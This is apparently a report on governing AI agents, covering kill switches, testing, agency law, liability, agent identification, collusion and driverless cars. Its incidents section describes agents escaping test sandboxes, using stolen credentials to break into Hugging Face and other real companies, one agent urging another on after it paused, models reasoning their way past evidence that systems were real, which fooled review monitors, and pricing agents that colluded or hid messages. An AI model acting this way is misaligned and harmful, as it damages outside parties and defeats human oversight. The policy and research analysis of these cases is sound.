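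Actions are easiest to undo inside a company's own systems. Databases can keep old versions, and backups can restore lost files, provided the agent can't delete the backups. But restoring Monday's backup on Wednesday also removes Tuesday's legitimate work, so reversing an error loses less work when people catch it early. The company can't undo what customers, suppliers or strangers have already done in response to the agent's actions.

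An automatic shutdown can fail, leaving an agent running after staff have been alerted. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training sandbox used a gap in the network filtering to query an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).

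An agent changing 20 customer records a minute in the same situation would have changed about 3,240 by the time staff stopped it. If a working switch had stopped it 35 seconds after the employee acknowledged the alert, it would have changed about 310. A faster switch could hardly reduce that number, because nearly all of those changes would have happened before anyone decided to use the switch.

Stopping an agent halfway can also do harm. If it has moved 6,000 of 10,000 records to a new system, neither system is complete, so designers need to decide in advance what state an interrupted agent should leave its work in. Stan reports that US lawmakers have proposed bills on AI kill switches and that California's governor ordered officials to advance one. Experts doubt that a switch would be enough, because large models run across many data centres built to keep running when one part fails, and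 the developer may not control all of them.

### Testing what an agent does

To test an agent that takes actions, a tester has to build a simulated environment, such as an imitation company with email, a customer database and written policies. The agent carries out a whole task there, and the tester compares the resulting database with the state it should be in. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark from the company Sierra, works roughly this way, with a simulated customer who makes requests such as refunds and exchanges.

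A benchmark score should cover the agent's compliance and side effects as well as its success. For example, an agent might complete 80 of 100 refund requests, but break the refund policy in 15 of those 80 and change an unrelated record in another five. Its score would be 80% if every completed request counted, but 60% if those 20 were excluded. Some tasks should also have no acceptable solution, so that testers can see whether the agent gives up.

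Connecting such an environment to real services makes it more realistic, but the test can then do damage. Security tests are especially risky because testers instruct the agent to break into something and usually switch off the normal safeguards to measure everything the model can do.

### The 2026 incidents

In May 2026, OpenAI began training a research model that it didn't intend to release. Many of the model's environments had no internet access and gave agents no way to contact each other, but the agents could install software packages through a shared internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents began leaving each other notes in this service on 12 May, and that one agent had reached the internet through it by 26 May.

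OpenAI had several chances to intervene. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a later security incident didn't understand its significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents overloaded the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online.

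The agents' test required them to exploit software flaws and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes. Some agents that were stuck looked for solutions elsewhere, found publicly exposed credentials of Hugging Face users and used them to get into Hugging Face's systems. They then ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained limited private data. One agent recognised that it should not harm real systems and paused, but another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

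Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and OpenAI connected that activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

Nearly every safeguard was present in some form. The agents had restricted permissions, but one shared service gave them more access than anyone had intended. Monitoring produced an alert, but the staff who saw it did not know what other staff had seen a month earlier. Rebuilding the service fixed the known flaws but did not make the agents any less persistent.

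Anthropic's incidents started with an ordinary configuration mistake. A partner's security tests were supposed to run offline, and the prompts told Claude that they did, but the internet was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases, and the September assessment added the fourth:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. It was available for about an hour, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
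- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The July report called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that everything was simulated. By September, Anthropic no longer accepted that explanation. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. New copies of the model that were shown the same results without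 the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. The company now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The same reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tried new monitors that review written reasoning after the event, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. An agent's monitor should give more weight to what a tool call would do than to the agent's explanation of why it is harmless.

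Anthropic then built a simulated test that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on real systems. The result is still a concern for anyone relying on the model to detect when isolation has failed.

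Other developers have had similar incidents. Meta disclosed in August that a model in development had entered a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). Google confirmed in September that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, the Indian Express reported. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed a different kind of incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The test required internet access, so it needed limits on what the model could do with that access rather than better isolation.

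### OpenAI's pauses and containment rules

OpenAI announced its first changes on 18 August, after a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It now requires stronger sandboxes for code that models write. It has also designed its networks so that breaking into one service isn't enough to reach the internet, which addresses the flaw its agents used in the spring.

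Under OpenAI's monitoring rules, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as running the monitored models, so a smaller company might find it hard to copy.

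The agent that contacted an outside chatbot got out a month later. If its alert counted as critical, staff took about five times as long to stop it as the new rule allowed. OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

OpenAI now gives its advanced models a stored copy of the web during training instead of live access, Kitson reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). This is sensible because a model can still learn to search and read pages, but nothing it submits reaches a real website. However, the model can't learn how to act on a live service, or show how it would act there, so some of the risk of harmful actions moves to the first people who use it online.

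On 18 November OpenAI published rules for research, use by its own staff and release to customers. During research, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An automatic stop was also supposed to work in September. The new one will be convincing only if OpenAI tests it regularly under realistic conditions and reports the failures.

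OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, also argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would become a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes the safety case standard as aspirational, and for now it decides for itself whether its documentation is good enough.

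### Whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models

The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and ask for access to them. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. The AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said that the first requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

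It isn't clear that the Act gives the AI Office authority over those environments. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and most of a provider's duties depend on that placement. The Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (虎嗅网, 2026) calls this a structural gap, because the OpenAI model that led the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release.

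One argument for a wider reading is that Article 2 excludes research and testing before release from the Act, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test in which an agent breaks into a real company is no longer confined to the laboratory. However, the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does to gather data on a system's intended use. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, because the companies running these tests thought they were simulations.

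The other argument is that some of the models were commercial products. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July, copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and Anthropic describes several of its models as production models. A provider can't easily claim that a model on sale is a prototype just because one copy was running in a test. This seems the stronger argument, but it wouldn't apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use.

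Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Act was fully enforced and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Withdrawal and recall are designed for products that customers already have. They would do little about a model that never left its developer's servers, and the Hugging Face agents did their damage from their developer's servers. Several proposed laws would regulate internal testing directly.

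## Dealing with other people and other agents: authority, liability and group effects

Permissions and logs help a company control its own agent, but outsiders can't see them. When an agent buys, pays, negotiates or signs for someone, the business on the other side needs to know whom the agent represents and what it may agree to. A seller dealing with a human buyer can phone the buyer's office, or become suspicious if a junior clerk seems too eager to sign a five-year lease. An AI agent can send a fluent offer in seconds, and nothing in the offer shows whether anyone authorised it.

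Similarly, a company can test its own agent thoroughly and still not know what will happen when it interacts with other agents, because each agent reacts to what the others do.

### What agency law offers

Agency law covers people who act for others. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), an agency relationship arises in American law when two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. A contract that the agent makes within their authority binds the principal.

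*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes two main kinds of authority. Actual authority comes from the principal, either expressly or by implication. If a restaurant chain tells a manager to buy ovens for up to $10,000, the manager has express authority to buy them and probably has implied authority to arrange delivery. Ostensible authority comes from what the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to believe. If the chain has always paid for the manager's $15,000 orders, a supplier who reasonably relies on that history can probably enforce another such order, even if the chain has since imposed a lower limit without telling anyone.

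The principal therefore can't escape a deal just by pointing to a private instruction. This rule is useful for AI agents, whose limits are often set in a prompt or settings page that no supplier will see. But ostensible authority has to come from the principal's conduct, so an agent can't create it by claiming to have a large budget.

Human agents also owe their principals loyalty, which means they must act for the principal's benefit and avoid conflicts of interest. They generally need the principal's permission to hand the job to someone else.

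### Where software fits badly

An AI agent can't agree to be anyone's agent in the way the definition requires. It has no legal personality, so it can't owe a debt or be a defendant. According to Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI*, it is an open question in the UK whether AI agents are legally "agents". *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that the lack of personhood also makes it harder to hold a person vicariously liable, meaning liable for a wrong someone else committed.

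Courts can often avoid the question by treating the software as a tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses the Indian Contract Act alongside the common law, predicts that a court would treat the system as the deployer's instrument and hold the deployer bound. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in 2024, in a case where Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay.

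Treating the agent as a tool works well when it does roughly what its user asked, but less well when it has a lot of discretion. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses the law and economics of agency to identify problems with information, authority and loyalty. A human agent must tell the principal about important facts, but it is hard to establish what an AI agent "knows" or ought to know. The limits of its authority may be equally unclear. The instruction "Find us a good deal on office space" could be a request to list addresses or to sign a lease.

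Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents will work on software that operates at superhuman speed and scale. An employer can control a salesperson by paying commission, reading reports and suing over bribes, but an AI agent has no use for commission, has no money to pay damages, and may complete a thousand deals before anyone reads its first report.

An agent can follow a user's instructions and still not serve their interests, because the company that built it may earn money from the sellers it recommends. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) lists the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant". An agent could steer people towards products that are more profitable for someone else, and personalisation would make this hard to notice. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) finds no requirement for developers and deployers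 to disclose such conflicts of interest. It proposes that these companies, which courts can order to pay, should owe users a duty of loyalty in consumer settings, particularly in finance and healthcare.

The hospital's purchasing agent now negotiates with suppliers' agents and can pay suppliers up to $5,000 at a time. A supplier's agent offers a discounted 12-month contract at $4,800 a month, and the hospital's agent accepts. Each payment is within the limit, but the contract commits the hospital to $57,600. The hospital may argue that its agent had no authority to sign a year's contract. The supplier may reply that the hospital has honoured similar contracts before. A limit on total commitments, which the supplier could see before signing, would have avoided the argument.

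Delegation makes authority harder to trace. Suppose someone asks a travel-booking agent to arrange a trip for at most $800, with refundable fares only. It passes the flight to one specialised agent and the hotel to another. If it forwards the budget but omits "refundable", the flight agent can follow its instructions and still buy a ticket the traveller did not authorise. If it gives each agent the full $800, they can spend $1,600 between them. Each handover should therefore include the original conditions, and the sub-agents' budgets should total no more than the budget being divided.

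*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that this kind of analysis relies heavily on the common law and leaves out civil, international, religious and customary law. This is a fair objection because agents trade across borders, and a French or Indonesian court won't necessarily start from the same concepts. But the practical questions are much the same in any legal system, because sellers still need to know who will pay and buyers still need to know when a promise is binding.

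### What UK regulators expect

British regulators have mostly focused on which company is responsible rather than on the theory. The CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission and the communications regulator Ofcom published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* on 30 October 2026 through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The joint statement explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. In April, the DRCF had warned that agentic AI was outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control, according to an MLex summary (2026).

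The same product may concern all four regulators. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) mentions the forum's example of a retail assistant.

The clearest guidance on responsibility is the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), under which a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Giving the agent more autonomy therefore doesn't reduce the deployer's responsibility. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

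The CMA's guidance states, for example, that a business using an agent to handle refunds should train it on customers' statutory rights and the business's own returns policy, have someone with suitable experience review its conversations regularly, and fix problems quickly. The CMA also wants a human "actively checking" that decisions are correct. A shop with 50 refund requests a day can check every decision, but one with 50,000 will have to check a sample and will probably find some errors only after customers complain.

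The employee comparison works less well for a consumer's own agent. If a personal agent cancels the wrong broadband contract, the consumer, the agent's supplier and the broadband company may all deny that it was their mistake. The CMA considers a hypothetical case of this kind and calls for confirmation before high-risk actions, good logs, and clear liability if the agent exceeds its instructions, but it doesn't say how the three should divide the loss.

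The FCA addressed part of this problem in November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which mainly covers agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Albu reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible, whether the firm built the system or bought it. A firm should also prepare for customers who send agents to deal with it. It needs to know when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help.

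The FCA also asks firms to consider whether they should accept payments that an agent orders or makes from a digital wallet it controls, and what liabilities they would take on. A bank could reasonably accept an agent's $40 grocery payment but refuse a $40,000 transfer until the customer confirms it.

A company that calls itself a technology company can still be subject to financial regulation. An agent that compares loans may be giving information, while one that arranges a loan may be doing credit broking, which can require FCA authorisation. An update or a user's request can move an agent from comparing loans to arranging them, so the FCA plans to keep assessing these services as they change.

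In November, the regulators sent ministers a joint letter on personal agents, complaining that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore also criticises the government for having no public position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. A mistaken benefit claim can matter far more than a bad purchase, and the claimant can't switch to another provider.

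### The French competition authority's concern

According to *Opinion 26-A-05* (2026) by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. When the authority adopted the opinion in July, agents available in France could recommend products to users but could not yet buy them.

The authority observes that some agents are becoming platforms through which people reach other companies' services without leaving the agent. Customers can still find a low-ranked shop by scrolling down a search engine's results, but if an agent picks one product and buys it, they may never see the alternatives. This would give the agent's supplier a great deal of power over sellers, including the power to charge them for access. Agency law does little to help those sellers, because the agent owes its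 loyalty to the buyer.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm

Suppose one company trains a model, another builds a booking agent on it, and a travel firm uses the agent. The agent then cancels a stranger's hotel booking. The stranger has no contract with any of these companies. The travel firm may blame the agent's builder, and the builder may blame the model. The evidence that could show who was at fault is probably on servers the stranger can't access.

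The think tank interface calls this the "many hands" problem, and adds that an agent's unpredictable decisions make it hard to show that a harm was preventable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) similarly finds no established legal doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents.

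Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Claimants still have to prove the rest of their case. Srinivasan (2026) argues that the law assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, which may not exist when an agent brings in other companies' agents during a task. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require traceability before harm occurs, so that courts don't have to improvise.

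Strict liability makes a claimant's case easier, because the claimant must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo doubts that American courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts consider AI socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

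The EU has chosen strict liability for products, and its revised Product Liability Directive counts software and AI systems as products. Member states must adopt it into national law by December 2026. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains, a producer can be liable for a defect that arises from what a system learned after release. A court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows damage and the defendant withholds technical evidence the court ordered it to produce. This presumption helps claimants when the evidence is on the developer's servers.

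But the Directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data. It won't help a business whose agent agreed to a bad price, and agents that trade are likely to cause a lot of purely financial harm. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but announced its withdrawal in February 2025.

Others think existing law can mostly handle AI agents. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI providers, makes this argument about consumer-protection and product-liability law. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) finds that AI largely fits traditional liability rules. According to the Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch wants targeted refinements of tort law because the distinctive problems are limited to complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. However, many agents are complex systems, so these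 problems could be common.

On developers' share of liability, an article in Lawfare argues that they are generally best placed to prevent harm, since they choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost through their prices. This is convincing when a fault appears at hundreds of customers, but less so when one travel firm lets its agent cancel bookings without any check, which the developer could neither see nor prevent. To distinguish these cases, a court needs to know whether the same model failed elsewhere. Deployers rarely have that information, so requiring developers to keep and disclose incident records might help claimants as much as a new liability rule would.

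### Identifying agents to outsiders

A seller who receives an offer from an unknown agent could use some combination of these:

| Measure | What the seller can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which agent this is, and whether the seller has dealt with it before | Sellers can use it to track the agent's user |
| Register | Which company answers for the agent, and whether anyone has suspended it | Its operator can exclude competitors or let entries go out of date |
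| Signed mandate | Who authorised the agent, for what, and until when | It proves authority but not good judgement |

An identifier is most useful if it refers to one running copy of an agent. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, so the model's name alone doesn't show who has to pay. Two copies may also have different tools, memories and instructions.

For example, a company called Smith Ltd could write a mandate, a short digital document that allows its agent to buy office chairs for up to $2,000 in total until Friday. Smith signs the mandate with a secret key, and the agent sends the signed mandate with each offer. The seller's software checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but not create one. The software then checks the price and date, and checks a register to see whether Smith has withdrawn the mandate or already used up the budget.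 Both sides keep a copy in case of a dispute. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses signed mandates for purchases.

The CMA expects that reliable ways to verify an agent's identity and authority will become essential as agents start to make contracts. It suggests that the UK's digital identity scheme could provide part of the infrastructure for this. Without reliable verification, a seller must either trust strangers' agents or refuse them all.

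Identifying agents could greatly reduce their users' privacy. If a person's agent uses the same identifier at a pharmacy, a bookshop and a divorce lawyer's website, those businesses can combine what they know. Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* discusses the opposite possibility, that agents could let consumers stay anonymous. Identification and anonymity are partly compatible. An agent could show each seller a different identifier, with proof that a company is responsible for it, and the register's operator could reveal the customer's identity only after a serious dispute. But the operator would then hold a list linking each customer's identifiers, which would be a tempting target for hackers and governments.

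Registers can also harm competition. If the largest marketplaces accept only agents that a few large companies have certified, a small developer may be unable to sell a good agent. The 84% market share in the French opinion makes this a realistic concern. The CMA recommends open technical standards and common approaches to permissions and logging, so that agents can work across platforms and users can switch. Governments could also require identification only where it is needed. A signed mandate makes sense for a mortgage, but an agent that only reads a bus timetable has little need for one.

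Identification doesn't make an agent trustworthy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials in the 2026 incidents, and an agent that steals a valid key would look legitimate until someone revoked the key.

### Errors and congestion among agents

Even if every agent has an honest owner and a valid mandate, agents working together can produce a result that no owner wanted. Suppose a research agent estimates that a new hotel will need "about 500" towels. A planning agent drops the word "about", and a purchasing agent places a non-refundable order for 500. Each did its own job reasonably well, but the purchasing agent had no indication that the figure was an estimate it should check before ordering.

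Using more agents can also help catch errors if their mistakes differ. If three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If all three run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 90% of the time. Because three companies hold most of the market, agents from different businesses will often share a model, so agreement between them may be weaker evidence than it seems.

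Congestion occurs when many agents make the same sensible choice. Suppose 40 restaurants' agents find that one wholesaler has the cheapest tomatoes, and each orders 100 crates. The wholesaler has 1,000 crates and cancels 30 of the orders, and those 30 agents rush to the next cheapest wholesaler and cause the same problem there. A test of one agent would miss this, because the simulated wholesaler would always have enough tomatoes.

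Speed can become more important than quality in markets where AI agents deal with each other. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast response 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. A business that learned this would have good reason to prioritise fast responses over improving its product.

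### Collusion without an agreement

Sellers' agents can also learn to keep prices high. Suppose two shops each earn $1,000 a week when they compete and $1,500 when both charge high prices. A shop that undercuts the other earns $2,000 a week until its competitor responds, after which both earn $1,000. If the response takes a month, undercutting earns the shop about $2,000 more than keeping its price high would have over that month. If an agent responds within a minute, the gain is about five cents. Prices can then stay high without either shop proposing it to the other, because undercutting is no longer worthwhile.

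The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) cites an experiment in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language-model agents set the prices of competing products over 300 rounds. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, as most businesses would, and didn't mention collusion. The agents saw past prices and profits but couldn't message each other. They settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the prompt affected how high those prices were.

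The results may not hold in every market with pricing agents. Keppo and colleagues (2026), also cited by the CMA, found that having more agents, and more varied ones, can reduce the risk. The CMA sees no consensus in the research. Evidence from real markets is limited, but Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations is suggestive. Where two stations competed, margins rose only when both had adopted pricing software, so nobody could have predicted the rise by studying one station's software alone.

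Agents that can communicate can coordinate in more ways. In early 2026, Andon Labs ran a version of its Vending-Bench benchmark in which agents managed competing vending machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to charge the same prices, $2.50 for most items and $3 for water. Anyone reading the emails could have spotted the agreement. But the CMA describes work by Motwani and colleagues in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather.

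UK law clearly prohibits companies from using software to carry out a price-fixing agreement. In a 2016 case, two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Companies can also break the law by exchanging sensitive information through a shared pricing service. The law is less clear when separate agents merely react to each other, because the main prohibition requires an agreement or a concerted practice. The CMA can instead open a market investigation, which lets it address the harm without proving that the companies had a common understanding.

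That power is useful, but an investigation comes after prices have risen. The CMA also advises businesses to stress-test their prompts beforehand and consider explicit instructions against collusion, since an ordinary audit of the algorithm might not be enough. Its own staff screen markets for suspicious patterns. Screening is probably the more important safeguard, because a company can usually test only its own agent, while a regulator can compare prices across companies.

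### Testing the group

A famous pricing accident from 2011 shows why individual tests fail. Two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to price the same biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's, perhaps because it didn't have the book and planned to buy a copy if anyone ordered one. After each round, prices had grown by a factor of:

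0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

At one round of price changes a day, a $100 book would cost more than $1 million after 39 days. The real price rose above $23 million before someone noticed. If a tester had held the competitor's price at $100, the first program would have charged $99.83 and the second $127.06, and both would have passed the test.

Modern agents are much less rigid and might well notice that $23 million is too much for a biology book. But they can also influence each other in ways that simple programs can't. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, one agent paused and another posted a go-ahead. Testing the cautious agent alone would have been reassuring, but it would have missed the other agent's influence.

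Testers therefore need to run groups of agents and vary their members. They could start with ten copies of one agent, replace some with agents from other companies, add one that lies or has outdated information, and then halve supply. They should measure each agent's success as well as results for the whole group, such as prices, failed orders and how far an error spreads. Even a good group test will miss some things, because in real markets a company's agents deal with agents that belong to others, who can change them without notice.

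Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework has begun to cover this. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it adds risks from multi-agent systems and treats third-party agents and system complexity as factors that make harm more likely. It distinguishes the responsibilities of platform providers from those of system providers and app developers. It also recommends managing changes carefully, so that a small modification to one part doesn't cascade through the rest. For example, a company that updates its planning agent should retest the purchasing agent that depends on it, even if the purchasing agent itself hasn't changed. Because the framework addresses organisations that deploy agents, it is less useful for open markets where no single organisation is in charge.

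### Trading halts as a model

Financial markets have dealt with fast automated traders for decades. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes and then mostly recovered. American regulators later found that in one 14-second period, high-frequency traders had bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts, largely among themselves, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. An automatic mechanism then paused trading in those futures for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

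US exchanges now generally halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, trading stops for the day. A halt gives people time to look at what is happening, which they can't do while thousands of programs are reacting to each other. Nobody has to find the faulty program or prove that a trader did something wrong before trading stops.

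Halts can also make things worse. China introduced one in January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market early on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from selling. Agents that knew a marketplace's threshold might do the same.

An online marketplace or payment network could adopt something similar, such as a pause when the price of a product triples in an hour or when cancelled orders suddenly multiply. The system would need exceptions for essential goods, because a 15-minute delay does little harm to someone buying shares but could matter a great deal to someone ordering blood for surgery. It would also need a way to restart without releasing all the delayed orders at once.

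The comparison works only where trade goes through a central point. A stock exchange records every order placed on it, can identify the firms that placed them and can stop them all. Agents that negotiate by email and pay through different banks have no such central point, so nobody can notice the pattern in time or stop the trading.

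## Acting in the physical world: vehicles and robots

A stock exchange can halt trading for 15 minutes while people work out what went wrong, but a car on a freeway keeps moving while someone decides whether to stop it. At 29 metres a second (about 65 miles an hour), the car travels about 44 metres in 1.5 seconds, and hard braking takes roughly another 60 metres. It would therefore hit a worker standing 90 metres ahead even if a supervisor saw the danger at once and reacted in 1.5 seconds. A car that braked by itself without that delay would stop about 30 metres short of the worker.

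There isn't time for a human to approve each action a vehicle or robot takes, and restoring a backup can't undo an injury such as a crushed hand. Testing is also harder, because when engineers replay a recorded drive in simulation, a cyclist in the recording won't react to anything the new software does differently. The machine therefore has to handle emergencies itself, and someone has to decide in advance where it may operate. Regulators have the most experience of this with driverless cars, and in 2026 they used most of their tools on Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business.

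### Automation levels and operating conditions

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in briefly, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly, ready to take over |
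| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over when asked |
| 4 | Drives under certain conditions and copes with its own failures | Nothing, and need not be there |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Nothing |

Waymo's cars are at Level 4, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. The systems widely sold to the public are at Level 2, where monotony wears down drivers' attention and many people trust the car too much. Level 3 cars are very rare, and Level 5 cars don't exist.

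The SAE levels of driving automation describe how a person and a machine divide the work, not how well the machine drives. A Level 4 shuttle that circles a car park may drive much worse than a Level 2 car on a motorway. Several proposed scales of autonomy for AI agents copy the SAE levels, and they also don't measure how well an agent does its work.

A Level 4 label means little without the conditions attached to it, which engineers call the operational design domain. These can include roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A map defines part of Waymo's domain in Northern California, and a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission shows that the state approved a larger map on 21 November 2025.

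A company can restrict where and when its cars drive much faster than it can repair their software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather-related controls and new maps that same day to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. When Waymo filed this report in May, it was still developing a permanent fix.

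### Permits and safety cases

California issues autonomous vehicle permits in stages. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. For cars, it must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies had permission to test with a driver and six had permission to test without one. Companies need separate permission to charge passengers, under rules that the CPUC (2026) cited when it approved a Waymo filing in August.

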